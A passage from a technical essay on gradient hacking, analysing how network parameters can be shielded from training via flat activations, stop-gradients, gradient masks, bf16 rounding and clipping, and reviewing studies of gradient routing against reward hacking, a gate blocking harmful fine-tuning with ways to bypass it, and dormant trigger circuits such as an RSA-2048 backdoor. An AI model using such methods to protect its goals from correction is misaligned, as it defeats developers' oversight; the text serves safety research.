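So no such C can exist. The commenter objected that C might still depend on the copies when they disagree. Leogao replied that the copies' outputs would then make no difference whenever they agreed, which is a problem if the scheme is meant to stabilise different possible functions. The commenter also said that the proposal had not involved dedicated logic for comparing the copies. But the proof doesn't require C to be dedicated logic, because C just describes how the output of the rest of the network depends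 on the two copies.

Strictly, the proof does not cover the minimum, which has a kink at each of the uncountably many points where its inputs are equal. The chain rule that Bolte and Pauwels proved covers this case. Along the path where both inputs equal t, the minimum is t, which rises at a rate of 1. The two slopes that software returns must therefore add up to 1 at almost every point of that path, and they do, whether the software splits the slope between the inputs or assigns it all to one. Backpropagation therefore cannot give both copies a slope of zero at every tie.

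The proof has a more important limit in its first step, which requires C to be flat at *every* value on which the copies might agree. Suppose instead that the copies only ever output 0 or 1. C then has to be flat only near those two values. One function that works is

C(f₁, f₂) = 3m² − 2m³, where m = (f₁ + f₂)/2

The function g outputs 0 when both copies output 0, and 1 when both output 1. Its slope with respect to each copy is 3m(1 − m), which is zero at both points. The slope must rise between them, and it reaches 0.75 when both copies output 0.5. This is consistent with the proof because g is not flat everywhere, but the copies never output 0.5. In practice they would need some room for error, since the slope is already 0.27 when both output 0.9. A saturated gate is flat over a wider region around each value.

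However, the second copy now adds nothing to the protection. The function 3t² − 2t³ is also flat at 0 and 1 when applied to one copy, so this is just another way to carry a protected bit. Leogao similarly said that if the combining function breaks the proof's assumptions, one might as well skip the redundancy and use a staircase.

Extra copies can make a network tolerate a large fault in one of them. With three copies a, b and c, the gate σ(20a + 20b + 20c − 30) outputs the majority value, so one copy can switch between 0 and 1 without changing the result. However, identical copies with identical connections get identical gradients, so training would move all three together.

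### Millidge's five properties

Millidge presents a broader case against shielding. He spent some time trying to build toy gradient hackers by hand without success, and he attributes the difficulty to five properties of gradient descent:

1. **Simultaneous.** The backward pass computes the sensitivity of the loss to every parameter, and each parameter gets its own update.
2. **Maximal.** The update follows the steepest downhill direction, so a network cannot steer it toward some other change that also lowers the loss.
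3. **Stateless.** Each update depends on the current slopes, so a network cannot offer a higher loss now in return for a lower one later.
4. **First-order.** The calculation ignores interactions between changes to different parameters. A circuit that punishes changes to another circuit therefore does not deter the update, and later updates remove the punishment.
5. **Infinitesimal.** Only very small changes count, so a sharp rise in the loss a short distance away has no influence on the update.

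The last four properties mainly concern threats and bargains. They also describe an idealised method. Adam, for example, is not stateless, because it keeps running averages of past gradients, and real steps are large enough to move a parameter from one plateau to another.

Millidge contrasts gradient descent with methods such as genetic algorithms, which accept helpful changes without searching for the steepest one. He expects these methods to be easier for a network to exploit. But flatness may protect a parameter less well against them than against gradient descent, because a random mutation can change a parameter even when its slope is zero. A mutation could move the gate's bias from −30 to −10 in one jump, and selection would keep the change if OR fitted the data better.

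Because of the first property, Millidge says that no part of a gradient hacker can shield itself as long as it is "differentiably connected to the network". Whether this is right depends on whether a dead unit counts as connected. Its weights lead to the loss through a ReLU, which has a well-defined slope everywhere except at its kink. If that is enough to make the unit connected, the claim is false, because the slope is zero on every training input and the weights get no updates. If "connected" instead means that some path to the loss has a nonzero slope, the dead unit is not connected, but the claim is nearly circular, since such a path already gives the parameter a nonzero gradient (apart from cancellation). A saturated sigmoid is connected in both senses, and its weights do get updates, but these may be too small to matter in a normal training run.

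Millidge's stronger point is that a gradient hacker has many parts to protect. Suppose a circuit H makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong outputs. Gradient descent can simultaneously damage H's internal workings, disrupt its inputs, weaken the connection from H to X, make X less responsive to H, and reduce X's influence on the final output. Shielding the weights inside H protects against only the first. The AND gate had the same problem on a small scale because its readout weight was unshielded. For H to keep its effect, every connection between it and the output also needs some protection, unless training would leave that connection unchanged anyway.

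### Leogao's three cases

In a follow-up to the EleutherAI group's attempt, leogao reached a similar view through a different argument. For a fixed training set, the loss is a fixed function of all the network's parameters, which leogao calls the full loss landscape. The weights determine a point on this landscape but cannot change its shape. A gradient hacker seems to change the shape only when we hold the hacker's own parameters fixed and look at how the loss depends on the others, which leogao calls a partial loss landscape. In real training the hacker's parameters also move, and they tend to drift in directions that make the hacker's objective easier to satisfy.

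Leogao had at first hoped to find a clever way to protect those parameters in a realistic architecture, but now considered the difficulty fundamental. Any gradient hacker would have to fall into one of three cases:

- **Convergent.** Training settles at a local minimum of the loss, and that minimum happens to suit the hacker.
- **Nonconvergent.** Some weakness in the optimiser or the architecture keeps training from reaching a minimum.
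- **Nonstationary.** The loss function itself changes during training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the network's actions affect the data it later learns from.

In Leogao's example of the convergent case, one minimum has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of 0.1, because the network at the second minimum does something extremely dangerous 1% of the time. Plateaus can create a harmless version of this. Suppose the AND gate has an exactly flat activation function, its output feeds a trainable readout weight and output bias, and the targets are those of OR. With the gate's bias at −30, the best readout outputs 1 on (1, 1) and 2/3 on the other three inputs, for a loss of about 0.083. With the bias at −10, the loss can be 0. But no small change to the gate affects any output, so the first solution is a true local minimum, and gradient descent will stay there.

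Exact shielding puts a network in the convergent case. Once the other parameters have reached their best values for the current plateau, no small change can lower the loss. This can happen in a fixed landscape because the flat region was there from the beginning.

A sigmoid gate is slightly different because its slope is never exactly zero, so the first solution is not a minimum. However, training may stop long before the network leaves that solution. In the same example, the gradient for the gate's bias starts at about −0.0000025, and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would need more than two million steps to turn AND into OR. Leogao counts such regions of very slow progress as nonconvergent, and notes that developers of very large models often stop before convergence because they have better uses for the computing power.

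Convergence guarantees do not necessarily help. Some that leogao lists ensure only that training approaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and a network can satisfy that condition with a parameter on any plateau. Another guarantees a global minimum, but only for ReLU networks with far more parameters than they need, random starting weights and well-separated data.

Leogao hoped to prove that, in a given architecture, no network that behaves like a gradient hacker can protect itself from gradients, which would rule out the convergent case for that architecture. The three premises do not prove this, because they allow a parameter to sit on one of several plateaus. Leogao acknowledged that activation functions with many separate saturated regions could create many bad critical points, but expected this to matter only in contrived architectures.

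## Blocking the update without flattening the function

The argument that a protected parameter cannot affect behaviour assumes that the training software computes the true gradient of the loss and that the optimiser applies the resulting update. If either assumption fails, a parameter can keep its full influence on the output and still not change. Several ordinary parts of training software have this effect, some by design and some by accident.

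### Stop-gradients

Suppose a network's output is v × stop(w × x), where "stop" is a stop-gradient, x = 2, w = 0.5 and v = 1.5. The output is 1.5, and raising w by 0.1 would raise it by 0.3. But the stop-gradient makes the gradient for w zero, whatever the target. A saturated sigmoid gives similar protection but can pass on only one bit, whereas the stop-gradient passes on the full value of w × x.

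The stop-gradient protects only what comes before it, and only along that path. The readout weight v still gets a gradient, equal to the output error times 1, so training can shrink v to zero or reverse its sign. If w also affects the output through another path, it gets a gradient through that path.

A network cannot create a true stop-gradient by changing its weights, because that instruction is part of the program that trains it. At most, it could use one that a developer added for another reason. Developers can find these by reading the code or by comparing computed slopes with measured ones. In the example, raising w by 0.001 changes the output by 0.003, but the computed slope is zero.

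### Masks that a developer sets

A mask multiplies chosen gradients by zero. Freezing a parameter is equivalent to always masking its gradient. Gradient routing sets the mask separately for each training example, so it can let only some examples update a given parameter.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used this against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. They added two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to each layer of a frozen model. A monitor flagged some of the answers that exploited the flaw. For those answers, they multiplied the gradient for the retain neurons by 0 and the gradient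 for the forget neurons by 2. For all other answers, they trained both sets normally. After training, they deleted the forget neurons.

Both sets were active while the model generated its answers, so the retain neurons had their full influence on the flagged answers but received no gradient from them.

The mask required two other changes to the training setup. Adam's rescaling would have cancelled much of the change in scale from the factors 0 and 2, so Ward and colleagues based it on the gradients before masking. They also left flagged answers out of the scoring average, which is the average for the same prompt that each answer is compared with. Otherwise, a high-scoring cheat would lower the honest answers' relative scores and so indirectly affect the retain neurons.

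In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution and code to check it. It could cheat by returning a check that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by removing a rule from the check, which the monitor missed. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using the first trick but used the second in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, it used the first trick in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never cheated after they deleted the forget neurons. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted the forget neurons without having routed any gradients, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

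The retain neurons are protected only from cheats that the monitor flags, because an undetected cheat updates both sets of neurons. In the puzzle test, undetected cheats stayed rare, perhaps because the model was already earning high scores with a cheat that the monitor did detect. The forget neurons may also learn something useful, which the model loses when developers delete them.

### Sampled tokens

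Some training setups contain a break in the gradient that nobody designed as a shield. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* gives the example of reinforcement learning on language models. The model samples a token from its output probabilities, and that token becomes part of its next input. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the sampled token the same, so no gradient passes back through the choice. But the token still carries a lot of information, and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it.

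Reinforcement learning gets around the break by using a different formula. For each sampled answer, the update follows

(slope of the log-probability of the answer) × (how much better than average its score was)

The final score therefore determines how the parameters that produced a token are updated, even though no gradient flows back through the token. Averaged over many samples, these updates follow the true gradient of the expected score.

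However, the average gradient can hide long waits between updates. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, the probability of A is σ(b), and only B earns a reward. As b rises, the expected reward falls at a rate of σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), the slope of the sigmoid. At b = 10, this rate is 0.000045. It averages a gradient of nearly 1 in magnitude when the model samples B, about once in 22,000 tries, and zero otherwise.

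Many current methods score about eight answers to the same prompt and compare each score with the group's average. If all eight answers choose A, they score the same and the gradient is exactly zero. At b = 10, only about one group in 2,750 would contain a B, so a run of 1,000 groups has about a 70% chance of never changing b. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case in failed training runs, where the gradient fell to zero once every answer in every group was wrong.

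Training on written examples removes this protection. If a developer supplies an example with token B, the usual loss is −log(1 − σ(b)), and its slope is σ(b), which is almost 1 at b = 10. The logarithm cancels the sigmoid's flatness, so a choice that reinforcement learning might never alter gets a nearly maximal gradient from the first example.

### Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator does the opposite of a stop-gradient. It applies a step function in the forward pass but treats the function's slope as 1 in the backward pass.

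Suppose a network rounds x to the nearest tenth, x is 0.32 and the target is 0.4. The output is 0.3. Ordinary backpropagation would leave x unchanged because the true slope of rounding is zero here. A straight-through estimator instead passes back the output error of −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each update raises x by 0.02. After two updates x is 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, so the error is zero and x stops changing.

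Developers use this method to train networks that contain rounding. Gao and Gao ran a model with rounded weights but applied the resulting gradients to the unrounded ones. This gives the slope at the rounded value instead of the true one, but the error is small when the rounding is fine. The method works only on steps that the developer knows about. A staircase that a network had built from sigmoids would still block gradients, because the software would treat it like any other group of units.

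### Clipping

Gradient clipping limits how far one update can move the parameters. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a set limit, the software shrinks every entry by the same factor. For example, if two parameters have gradients of 1,000 and 1 and the limit is 1, clipping reduces them to about 1 and 0.001. A very large gradient in one part of a network therefore slows learning everywhere else.

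Gradient clipping provides only partial shielding, and Adam removes much of it. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size, so if clipping shrinks the gradients by a similar factor at every step, the estimate shrinks too and the updates stay about the same size.

Clipping protects very large weights better. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a clipping limit of 1, no weight can move by more than 0.01 per step. A weight of 100,000, like some in Pope's meta-learned network, would need at least 10 million steps to reach zero. But training can change the network's behaviour long before then by changing smaller weights.

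Another kind of clipping, common in reinforcement learning, can reduce a gradient to exactly zero. Training often takes several steps on the same batch of answers, and a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov et al., 2026) used limits of a 28% rise and a 20% fall in its training runs. A token in a good answer that starts with a probability of 0.5 therefore stops contributing once its probability passes 0.64. The protection is brief because the limits reset with each new batch of answers, which came every four updates in those runs.

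### Updates too small to store

Rounding can protect a weight for a whole training run because computers store weights with limited precision. The float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits. The bf16 format, widely used for language models, keeps 8 and takes half the memory.

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart (0.01990, 0.02002, 0.02014). Suppose a weight is 0.02002 and the optimiser adds 0.000001. The exact result is 0.020021, but the nearest bf16 number is still 0.02002, so the stored weight doesn't change. Repeating the update a million times doesn't change it either, because each result is rounded back to 0.02002. The weight moves only if a single update is at least 0.00006, half the gap between neighbours.

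With Adam, this protection holds for any loss function. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) proved that an Adam step, excluding weight decay, cannot exceed the learning rate times √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)), where β₁ and β₂ are the fractions of the two running averages that Adam keeps at each step. With the usual settings for large language models, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the limit is 1.41 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a step of that size is too small to move the weight in the example. Weight decay at its usual strength is also too small to survive the rounding.

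The weight is therefore fully shielded, even though its gradient may be large and the output may depend strongly on it. The weight can also hold any of the thousands of bf16 values at that size or above. The earlier argument does not apply because the change in the stored weight is no longer proportional to the gradient.

What decides whether a weight is protected is its size. According to *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026), half the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the number itself. Weights more than about 256 to 512 times the learning rate therefore stay put, while smaller ones can move. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) calculated how many weights this protects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, when training stores its weights only in bf16:

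| Learning rate | Weights that never move |
|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% |
| 0.000005 | 90–91% |
| 0.00005 | 36–46% |

### What lost updates do to behaviour

Training can still change a network's behaviour through the weights that do move. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, tested how much this helps by fine-tuning two models that control robots from images and instructions. Singh trained them on simulated tasks, either with most of the weights stored in bf16 or with a full-precision float32 copy. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

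| Model and learning rate | Mostly bf16 | float32 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In SmolVLA runs with every trained weight in bf16, between 79% and 99% of the updates disappeared at the default learning rate. The model still learned most of what it could, presumably because the surviving updates were enough. At a lower rate, at least 96% disappeared, and the model learned almost nothing useful. The training loss fell in all of these runs, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

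The comparison has some limits. Both models were undertrained at the lower learning rates, and the gap for SmolVLA at its default rate shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned its movements more often. Singh also notes that losing small updates has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, so a higher rate might partly compensate.

This kind of accidental shielding is common. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training such models and found 9 with a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 without a full-precision copy. Five trained only small add-on modules, at learning rates high enough for full-sized updates to survive. The other four trained whole weight matrices. Singh also checked 40 SmolVLA models that other people had fine-tuned and published. In the typical one, 22% of the weights in the sampled matrices were still identical to the original.

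### Master weights and stochastic rounding

The standard remedy is to keep a float32 master copy of every weight. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the software rounds it to bf16 only when running the network. Near 0.02, float32 numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so an update of 0.000001 is not lost to rounding. After 62 such updates in the same direction, the master weight has moved more than half the gap between adjacent bf16 numbers, and the rounded weight changes to its next value.

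Updates are then delayed rather than lost. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five language models with reinforcement learning and found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. Nazemi and colleagues found that 99.42% of the bf16 weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model still had their original values after one update, and 98.84% did after four.

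The delay can matter because the rounded weights produce the model's behaviour. Gao and Gao gave a model 64 logic puzzles before and after a single update. Accuracy rose from 17% to 84% with float32 weights, but stayed at 19% for three consecutive updates with rounded weights. They estimated that the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights.

Stochastic rounding removes the lag on average. It rounds a number up or down at random, with a higher chance of choosing the nearer neighbour. If w lies between the bf16 numbers w⁻ and w⁺, then

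probability of rounding up = (w − w⁻)/(w⁺ − w⁻)

In the earlier example, the update of 0.000001 is about 1/122 of the gap, so the weight moves up by the full gap about once in 122 tries and otherwise stays where it is. The average change is exactly 0.000001, and in the same way an update of any size has an effect on average.

When Nazemi and colleagues rounded the master weights in this way, models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters learned as fast as they did in fp16, which has three more bits of precision than bf16. Gao and Gao also tried error feedback, which stores each rounding error and adds it back before the next rounding, so errors cannot build up. In 25 pairs of runs, their unbiased methods beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18 and lost in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points.

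Using stochastic rounding only in the weights that generate the answers was not enough. When Nazemi and colleagues did this, the model's average score levelled off well below what it reached in fp16, and when Gao and Gao did it, several runs collapsed. Gao and Gao solved the problem by computing the loss with the same rounded weights that had generated the answers. Nazemi and colleagues also used stochastic rounding when computing the loss, but found that a fresh random rounding each time worked as well as reusing one. Both groups also kept a float32 copy of the weights. Singh suggests stochastic rounding for developers who lack the memory for such a copy, but did not test it.

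### Gradients that round to zero

Rounding can also affect the gradient before it reaches the optimiser. Software commonly computes a sigmoid's slope from its stored output a, as a(1 − a). The largest bf16 number below 1 is 1 − 1/256, so any output within 1/512 of 1 rounds to 1. For a sigmoid this happens when

1/(1 + e^z) < 1/512, or z > ln 511 ≈ 6.2

The computed slope is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, although the true slope at 6.2 is about 0.002. In float32, the output rounds to 1 when the pre-activation exceeds about 17.3.

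The sigmoid behaves differently for negative z, because both formats can store extremely small numbers. At z = −10, the output and the computed slope are both about 0.000045, which bf16 can store. The output does not round to 0 until z is below about −87, or lower still in some software.

The AND gate built from a single sigmoid had weights of 20 and a bias of −30. In bf16, its slope is exactly zero when both inputs are 1 but nonzero when only one is, because z is then −10. If all three parameters were ten times larger, the pre-activations would be −300, −100 and 100, and every output would be exactly 0 or 1 in bf16. The gate would still compute AND, but the gradients for its weights and bias would be exactly zero on all four inputs, and even Adam cannot enlarge a zero gradient.

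Very small gradients can also round to zero by themselves, especially in fp16, where the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006. Developers therefore multiply the loss by a large number before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same number afterwards. If a gradient becomes too large to store, the software skips the update and lowers the multiplier.

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggests that a network might exploit this by producing a very large gradient in one place, so that the multiplier falls and small gradients elsewhere round to zero. Suppose a protected parameter has a gradient of 0.000000001. With a multiplier of 1,024, fp16 can store it, but with a multiplier of 1 it becomes zero. The largest number in fp16 is 65,504, so another gradient would have to exceed about 32,750 to force the multiplier down from 2 to 1. The network would also have to keep producing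 such gradients, because the software raises the multiplier again after a run of successful updates.

Overflows do happen by accident. In early tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, Nazemi and colleagues had frequent overflows in fp16 even with a multiplier of 1,024, and each one cancelled an update for the whole network. The trick would not work in bf16, because bf16 has as wide a range as float32 and needs no multiplier.

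### A gate for harmful training data

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to block gradients without changing the model's outputs. It is meant to let people fine-tune a released model on ordinary data but not on harmful data. The researchers inserted two fixed layers after the last layer of two language models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The layers act on the hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The cubic layer multiplies the whole list by a single number:

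y = s × h, where s = h W hᵀ

W is a fixed matrix that picks out the directions that hidden states from a set of harmful examples use least. The number s is the squared length of the part of h that lies in those directions, so it is close to zero for the harmful examples and usually larger for others. Every term in the layer's derivative contains hW, which is also close to zero for the harmful examples, so the layer lets little gradient through. But it also shrinks the hidden state, which would ruin the model's output. The inverse adapter repairs this by calculating

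h = y × (y W yᵀ)^(−1/3)

This works because y W yᵀ equals s³. On 500 harmless examples, the adapter recovered the original hidden states almost perfectly, and the model's top-ranked token never changed.

However, the inverse adapter restores the gradient as well as the hidden state. Together, the two layers return h unchanged, so their combined slope is 1. For example, if the hidden state is a single number, the cubic layer computes h³ and the adapter takes the cube root. At h = 0.01, the cubic layer's slope is 0.0003 and the adapter's is about 3,333, and their product is 1.

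The only exception is when s is exactly zero, which happens when h has no component in the directions that W picks out. The cubic layer then blocks the gradient completely, but it also outputs zeros whatever else h contains, so no adapter can recover the contents of h. Huang and colleagues recognise this collapse and report that exact zeros almost never occurred in their models. They had chosen the directions that the harmful examples used *least* because directions that none of them used ran out after only 13 to 91 examples. In exact arithmetic, the two layers therefore either pass the whole gradient or erase the hidden state, as expected from the earlier argument.

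What blocks the gradient in their experiments is a separate rule in the backward pass. For each hidden state, the software computes the ratio

r = (length of hW)/(length of h)

and sets the gradient to zero if r is at or below a threshold. This is a stop-gradient that switches on only for certain inputs. The paper credits the blocking to the cubic layer, but the layer's contribution is the matrix W, which the rule needs to compute r. Without the cubic layer and its inverse, the rule would block the same examples.

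### What the gate achieved

Huang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest ratio among their harmful reference examples, so the gate blocked all of them. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful data and measured how often attacks got a harmful answer. The last column shows the share of safe examples whose gradients the gate let through.

| Model and dataset | Before | After, undefended | After, with gate | Safe examples passed |
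|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Llama-8B, HarmfulBench | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Llama-8B, BeaverTails-H | 0.035 | 0.78 | 0.035 | 69% |
| Qwen-14B, JailbreakBench | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Qwen-14B, HarmfulBench | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Qwen-14B, BeaverTails-H | 0.07 | 0.215 | 0.07 | 79% |

With the gate, the success rate did not change in any of the six cases, as one would expect if fine-tuning changed nothing. Fine-tuning updated only the last five layers before the gate, and the gate blocked every harmful example. On JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, the same 100 examples were also used to build W, so those results show that the gate blocks the examples it was built from, but not that it would recognise new ones.

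BeaverTails-H gives a little more evidence, because Huang and colleagues held back 100 harmful examples when they built W. These held-back examples tended to have lower ratios than safe examples, but the two groups overlapped. A threshold high enough to block all the harmful ones also blocked 21% of the safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, so the models could not learn from those either.

The gate can also stop working while its own matrix and threshold stay fixed. Any training data that gets through changes the layers before the gate, and so changes the hidden states that the gate measures. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen on harmless data that differed from the data they had used to set the threshold:

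| Learning rate | Safe examples passed | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest learning rate, the gate let everything through. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data at a high learning rate, then on harmful data. Weights after the gate, such as those that turn the last hidden state into token probabilities, are unprotected from the start, although the experiments did not train them.

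Huang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot remove or bypass the protected part. This is a strong assumption for a model that people can download. The gate exists only in the training software and has no effect on the model's outputs, so an attacker could delete it without having to repair anything. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the inverse adapter with the model's next block to make the cubic layer harder to remove, but an attacker could still delete the gate and leave both layers in place. The assumption is more reasonable when a company fine-tunes the model for customers on its own computers, because the customers supply only the data.

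## Circuits that are silent in training and active afterwards

The argument that a protected parameter cannot affect behaviour covers only the inputs in the training data. The dead unit with weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of −10 outputs zero as long as x₁ and x₂ stay between 0 and 1. But suppose that, after training, the network receives an input with x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 0. Then

z = 12 − 0 − 10 = 2

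The ReLU outputs 2, and the readout weight of 3 adds 6 to the network's output. Training did not change the parameters involved because they had no effect on the output for any training input. A dormant circuit built from such units therefore avoids the usual tradeoff between protection and influence, since it is shielded from updates on the training inputs but can still affect the output on other inputs.

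### The digit classifier and RSA-2048

*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, leogao's follow-up post, gives an extreme example. It compares two networks that classify handwritten digits perfectly. In the first, the spare parameters do nothing. In the second, they check whether the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. If it does, the network outputs a plan to turn the universe into paperclips. No training image contains the factors, so the two networks have the same loss.

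The usual digit images have 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades each, or 6,272 bits, which leaves room for two factors of about 1,024 bits. A circuit could read two numbers from the image, multiply them, and compare the product with RSA-2048 bit by bit. A trigger unit with a weight of 1 on each matching bit and a bias of −2,047.5 would have a pre-activation of 0.5 if all 2,048 bits matched, and −0.5 or less otherwise. (The circuit would also have to reject 1 times RSA-2048 itself.)

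The units that multiply and compare can be active on every training image, but their weights get no gradient because they affect the output only through the trigger unit, which is dead. The units that write the plan stay silent if they need the trigger's signal to switch on. Only units that the digit classifier also uses get ordinary gradients.

Leogao accepts that the objective can be blamed for ignoring such inputs, but points out that this doesn't help in practice, since no loss can cover every possible input. Another idea is to penalise complexity. A network with a hidden second program must do everything the simplest harmless network does and more, so a perfect penalty would favour the harmless one. But the standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, can't be computed and has no gradient, and leogao considers weight decay a poor substitute.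 The example also assumes that the circuit already exists, and leogao thought it far-fetched that training would produce one.

### Nothing holds a dormant circuit in place

The training loss neither changes a dormant circuit nor corrects changes that come from elsewhere. If something moves the dead unit's bias from −10 to −9.9, the training outputs stay the same, so the gradient is still zero and the bias stays at −9.9. On the input (12, 0), the unit now outputs 2.1 instead of 2. Further changes can add up in the same way.

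Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, asked for something that does correct itself. They invited readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none could exist, under a precise definition. The network reads its own parameters, θ, as part of its input and trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Here L is the mean squared error. A setting θ* of the parameters counts as a gradient hacker if it meets three conditions:

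1. Some other setting has a lower loss.
2. Training returns to θ* from every starting point within some small distance of it.
3. At each of those starting points, some of the network's activations, averaged over the data, equal the gradient of the loss.

The second condition excludes dormant circuits. John Wentworth proposed a network at a local minimum, with an extra layer that computes the gradient but does not connect to the output. Another commenter objected that the extra layer's parameters could vary freely. If one of them starts 0.001 away from its value in θ*, it stays there because its gradient is zero. Wentworth replied that one could hard-code those parameters, which would take them out of training.

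A disconnected layer seemed like cheating to Larsen, who clarified that the gradient computation had to connect to the output. Larsen pointed out that setting the connecting weights to zero in θ* fails too. To compute the gradient, the network must represent the correct answers internally. If a connecting weight starts slightly away from zero, those answers leak into the output, and training uses the connection to make the network output them.

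James Payor offered what he called a troll example, a network whose weights and biases are all zero. Every unit outputs zero and every readout weight is zero, so no weight gets a gradient. Larsen answered that, on most datasets, such a network would not return to zero after a small change. If two weights in series are both moved to 0.01, and the input and target are both 1, the output is 0.0001. The error is then almost −1, and the gradient for each weight is about −0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update at first raises both weights by 10%. After about 50 updates, the output is more than half the target.

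Stephen Fowler, who also replied to the challenge, thought that requiring a return to one exact point was too strict, and suggested accepting any parameters that compute the same function. Dormant circuits that store bits do somewhat better by that standard. The RSA trigger unit works equally well with a bias of −2,047.4, so small changes do not need correcting. But the trigger fires on the wrong inputs if the bias rises above −2,047, and never fires if it falls below −2,048, in which case the loss on the digit images gives no gradient to repair it.

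### Weight decay shrinks what the circuit stores

Weight decay is the most predictable source of such changes. The update rule that Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, use for language models is typical. Besides the step that depends on the gradient, it subtracts

learning rate × decay × weight

from every weight. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a dormant weight by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of it is left. A useful weight shrinks too, but as soon as the shrinkage raises the loss, the gradient pushes it back.

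The next table shows the effect on the dead unit. The last column is what the unit adds to the network's output on the input (12, 0), with the readout weight also decaying.

| After 100,000 steps | Pre-activation | x₁ needed to wake it, if x₂ = 0 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | x₁ − 2x₂ − 10 | above 10 | 6 |
| Decay on weights and bias | 0.05x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 0.5 | above 10 | 0.015 |
| Decay on weights only | 0.05x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 10 | above 200 | 0 |

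If all parameters decay at the same rate, the pre-activation keeps its sign on every input. The unit stays dead in training and still activates at x₁ = 12, but its signal passes through two layers of decayed weights, which shrink it to about 0.25% of its former size. If the bias is exempt from decay, the threshold rises and x₁ = 12 no longer activates the unit. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues made a similar exemption when they were trying to create dead units. They penalised the scale parameters of the normalisation layers but not the shifts, because negative shifts help keep units inactive.

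Decay disables deeper circuits sooner. Suppose the dead unit's output of 2 feeds a second unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, giving it a pre-activation of 1. After the same decay on all parameters, the first unit outputs 0.1, and the second has a pre-activation of 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.045. The second unit no longer activates because the decay has shrunk its input signal twice, once in each layer, but its bias only once.

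These figures assume a constant learning rate. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the run, about 22% of each weight and about 5% of the two-layer signal survive. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would remove only 0.1% of each weight. If the software stores weights only in bf16, rounding can cancel the decay completely.

An L2 penalty inside the loss can shrink dormant weights much faster when the optimiser is Adam. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues chose this older form because Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, which moves units toward inactivity more quickly. A dormant weight gets its gradient only from the penalty, and Adam turns that gradient into nearly full-sized steps however weak the penalty is, unless the gradient is so small that Adam's ε matters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 1 would therefore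 reach zero in roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps.

Neither kind of decay is likely to reactivate a unit that its bias keeps silent, but a penalty that compares units can. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* studies a penalty that pushes the weight vectors in a layer to be perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. A unit with weights (−1, 0.2) and no bias is dead, since its pre-activation never exceeds −0.3. If an active unit in the same layer has weights (1, 0) and the task keeps them there, the penalty turns the dead unit's weights toward (0, 1). Its pre-activation then approaches x₂, and the unit becomes active again. The paper notes that the penalty does not guarantee this.

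### Normalisation can preserve a circuit or expose it

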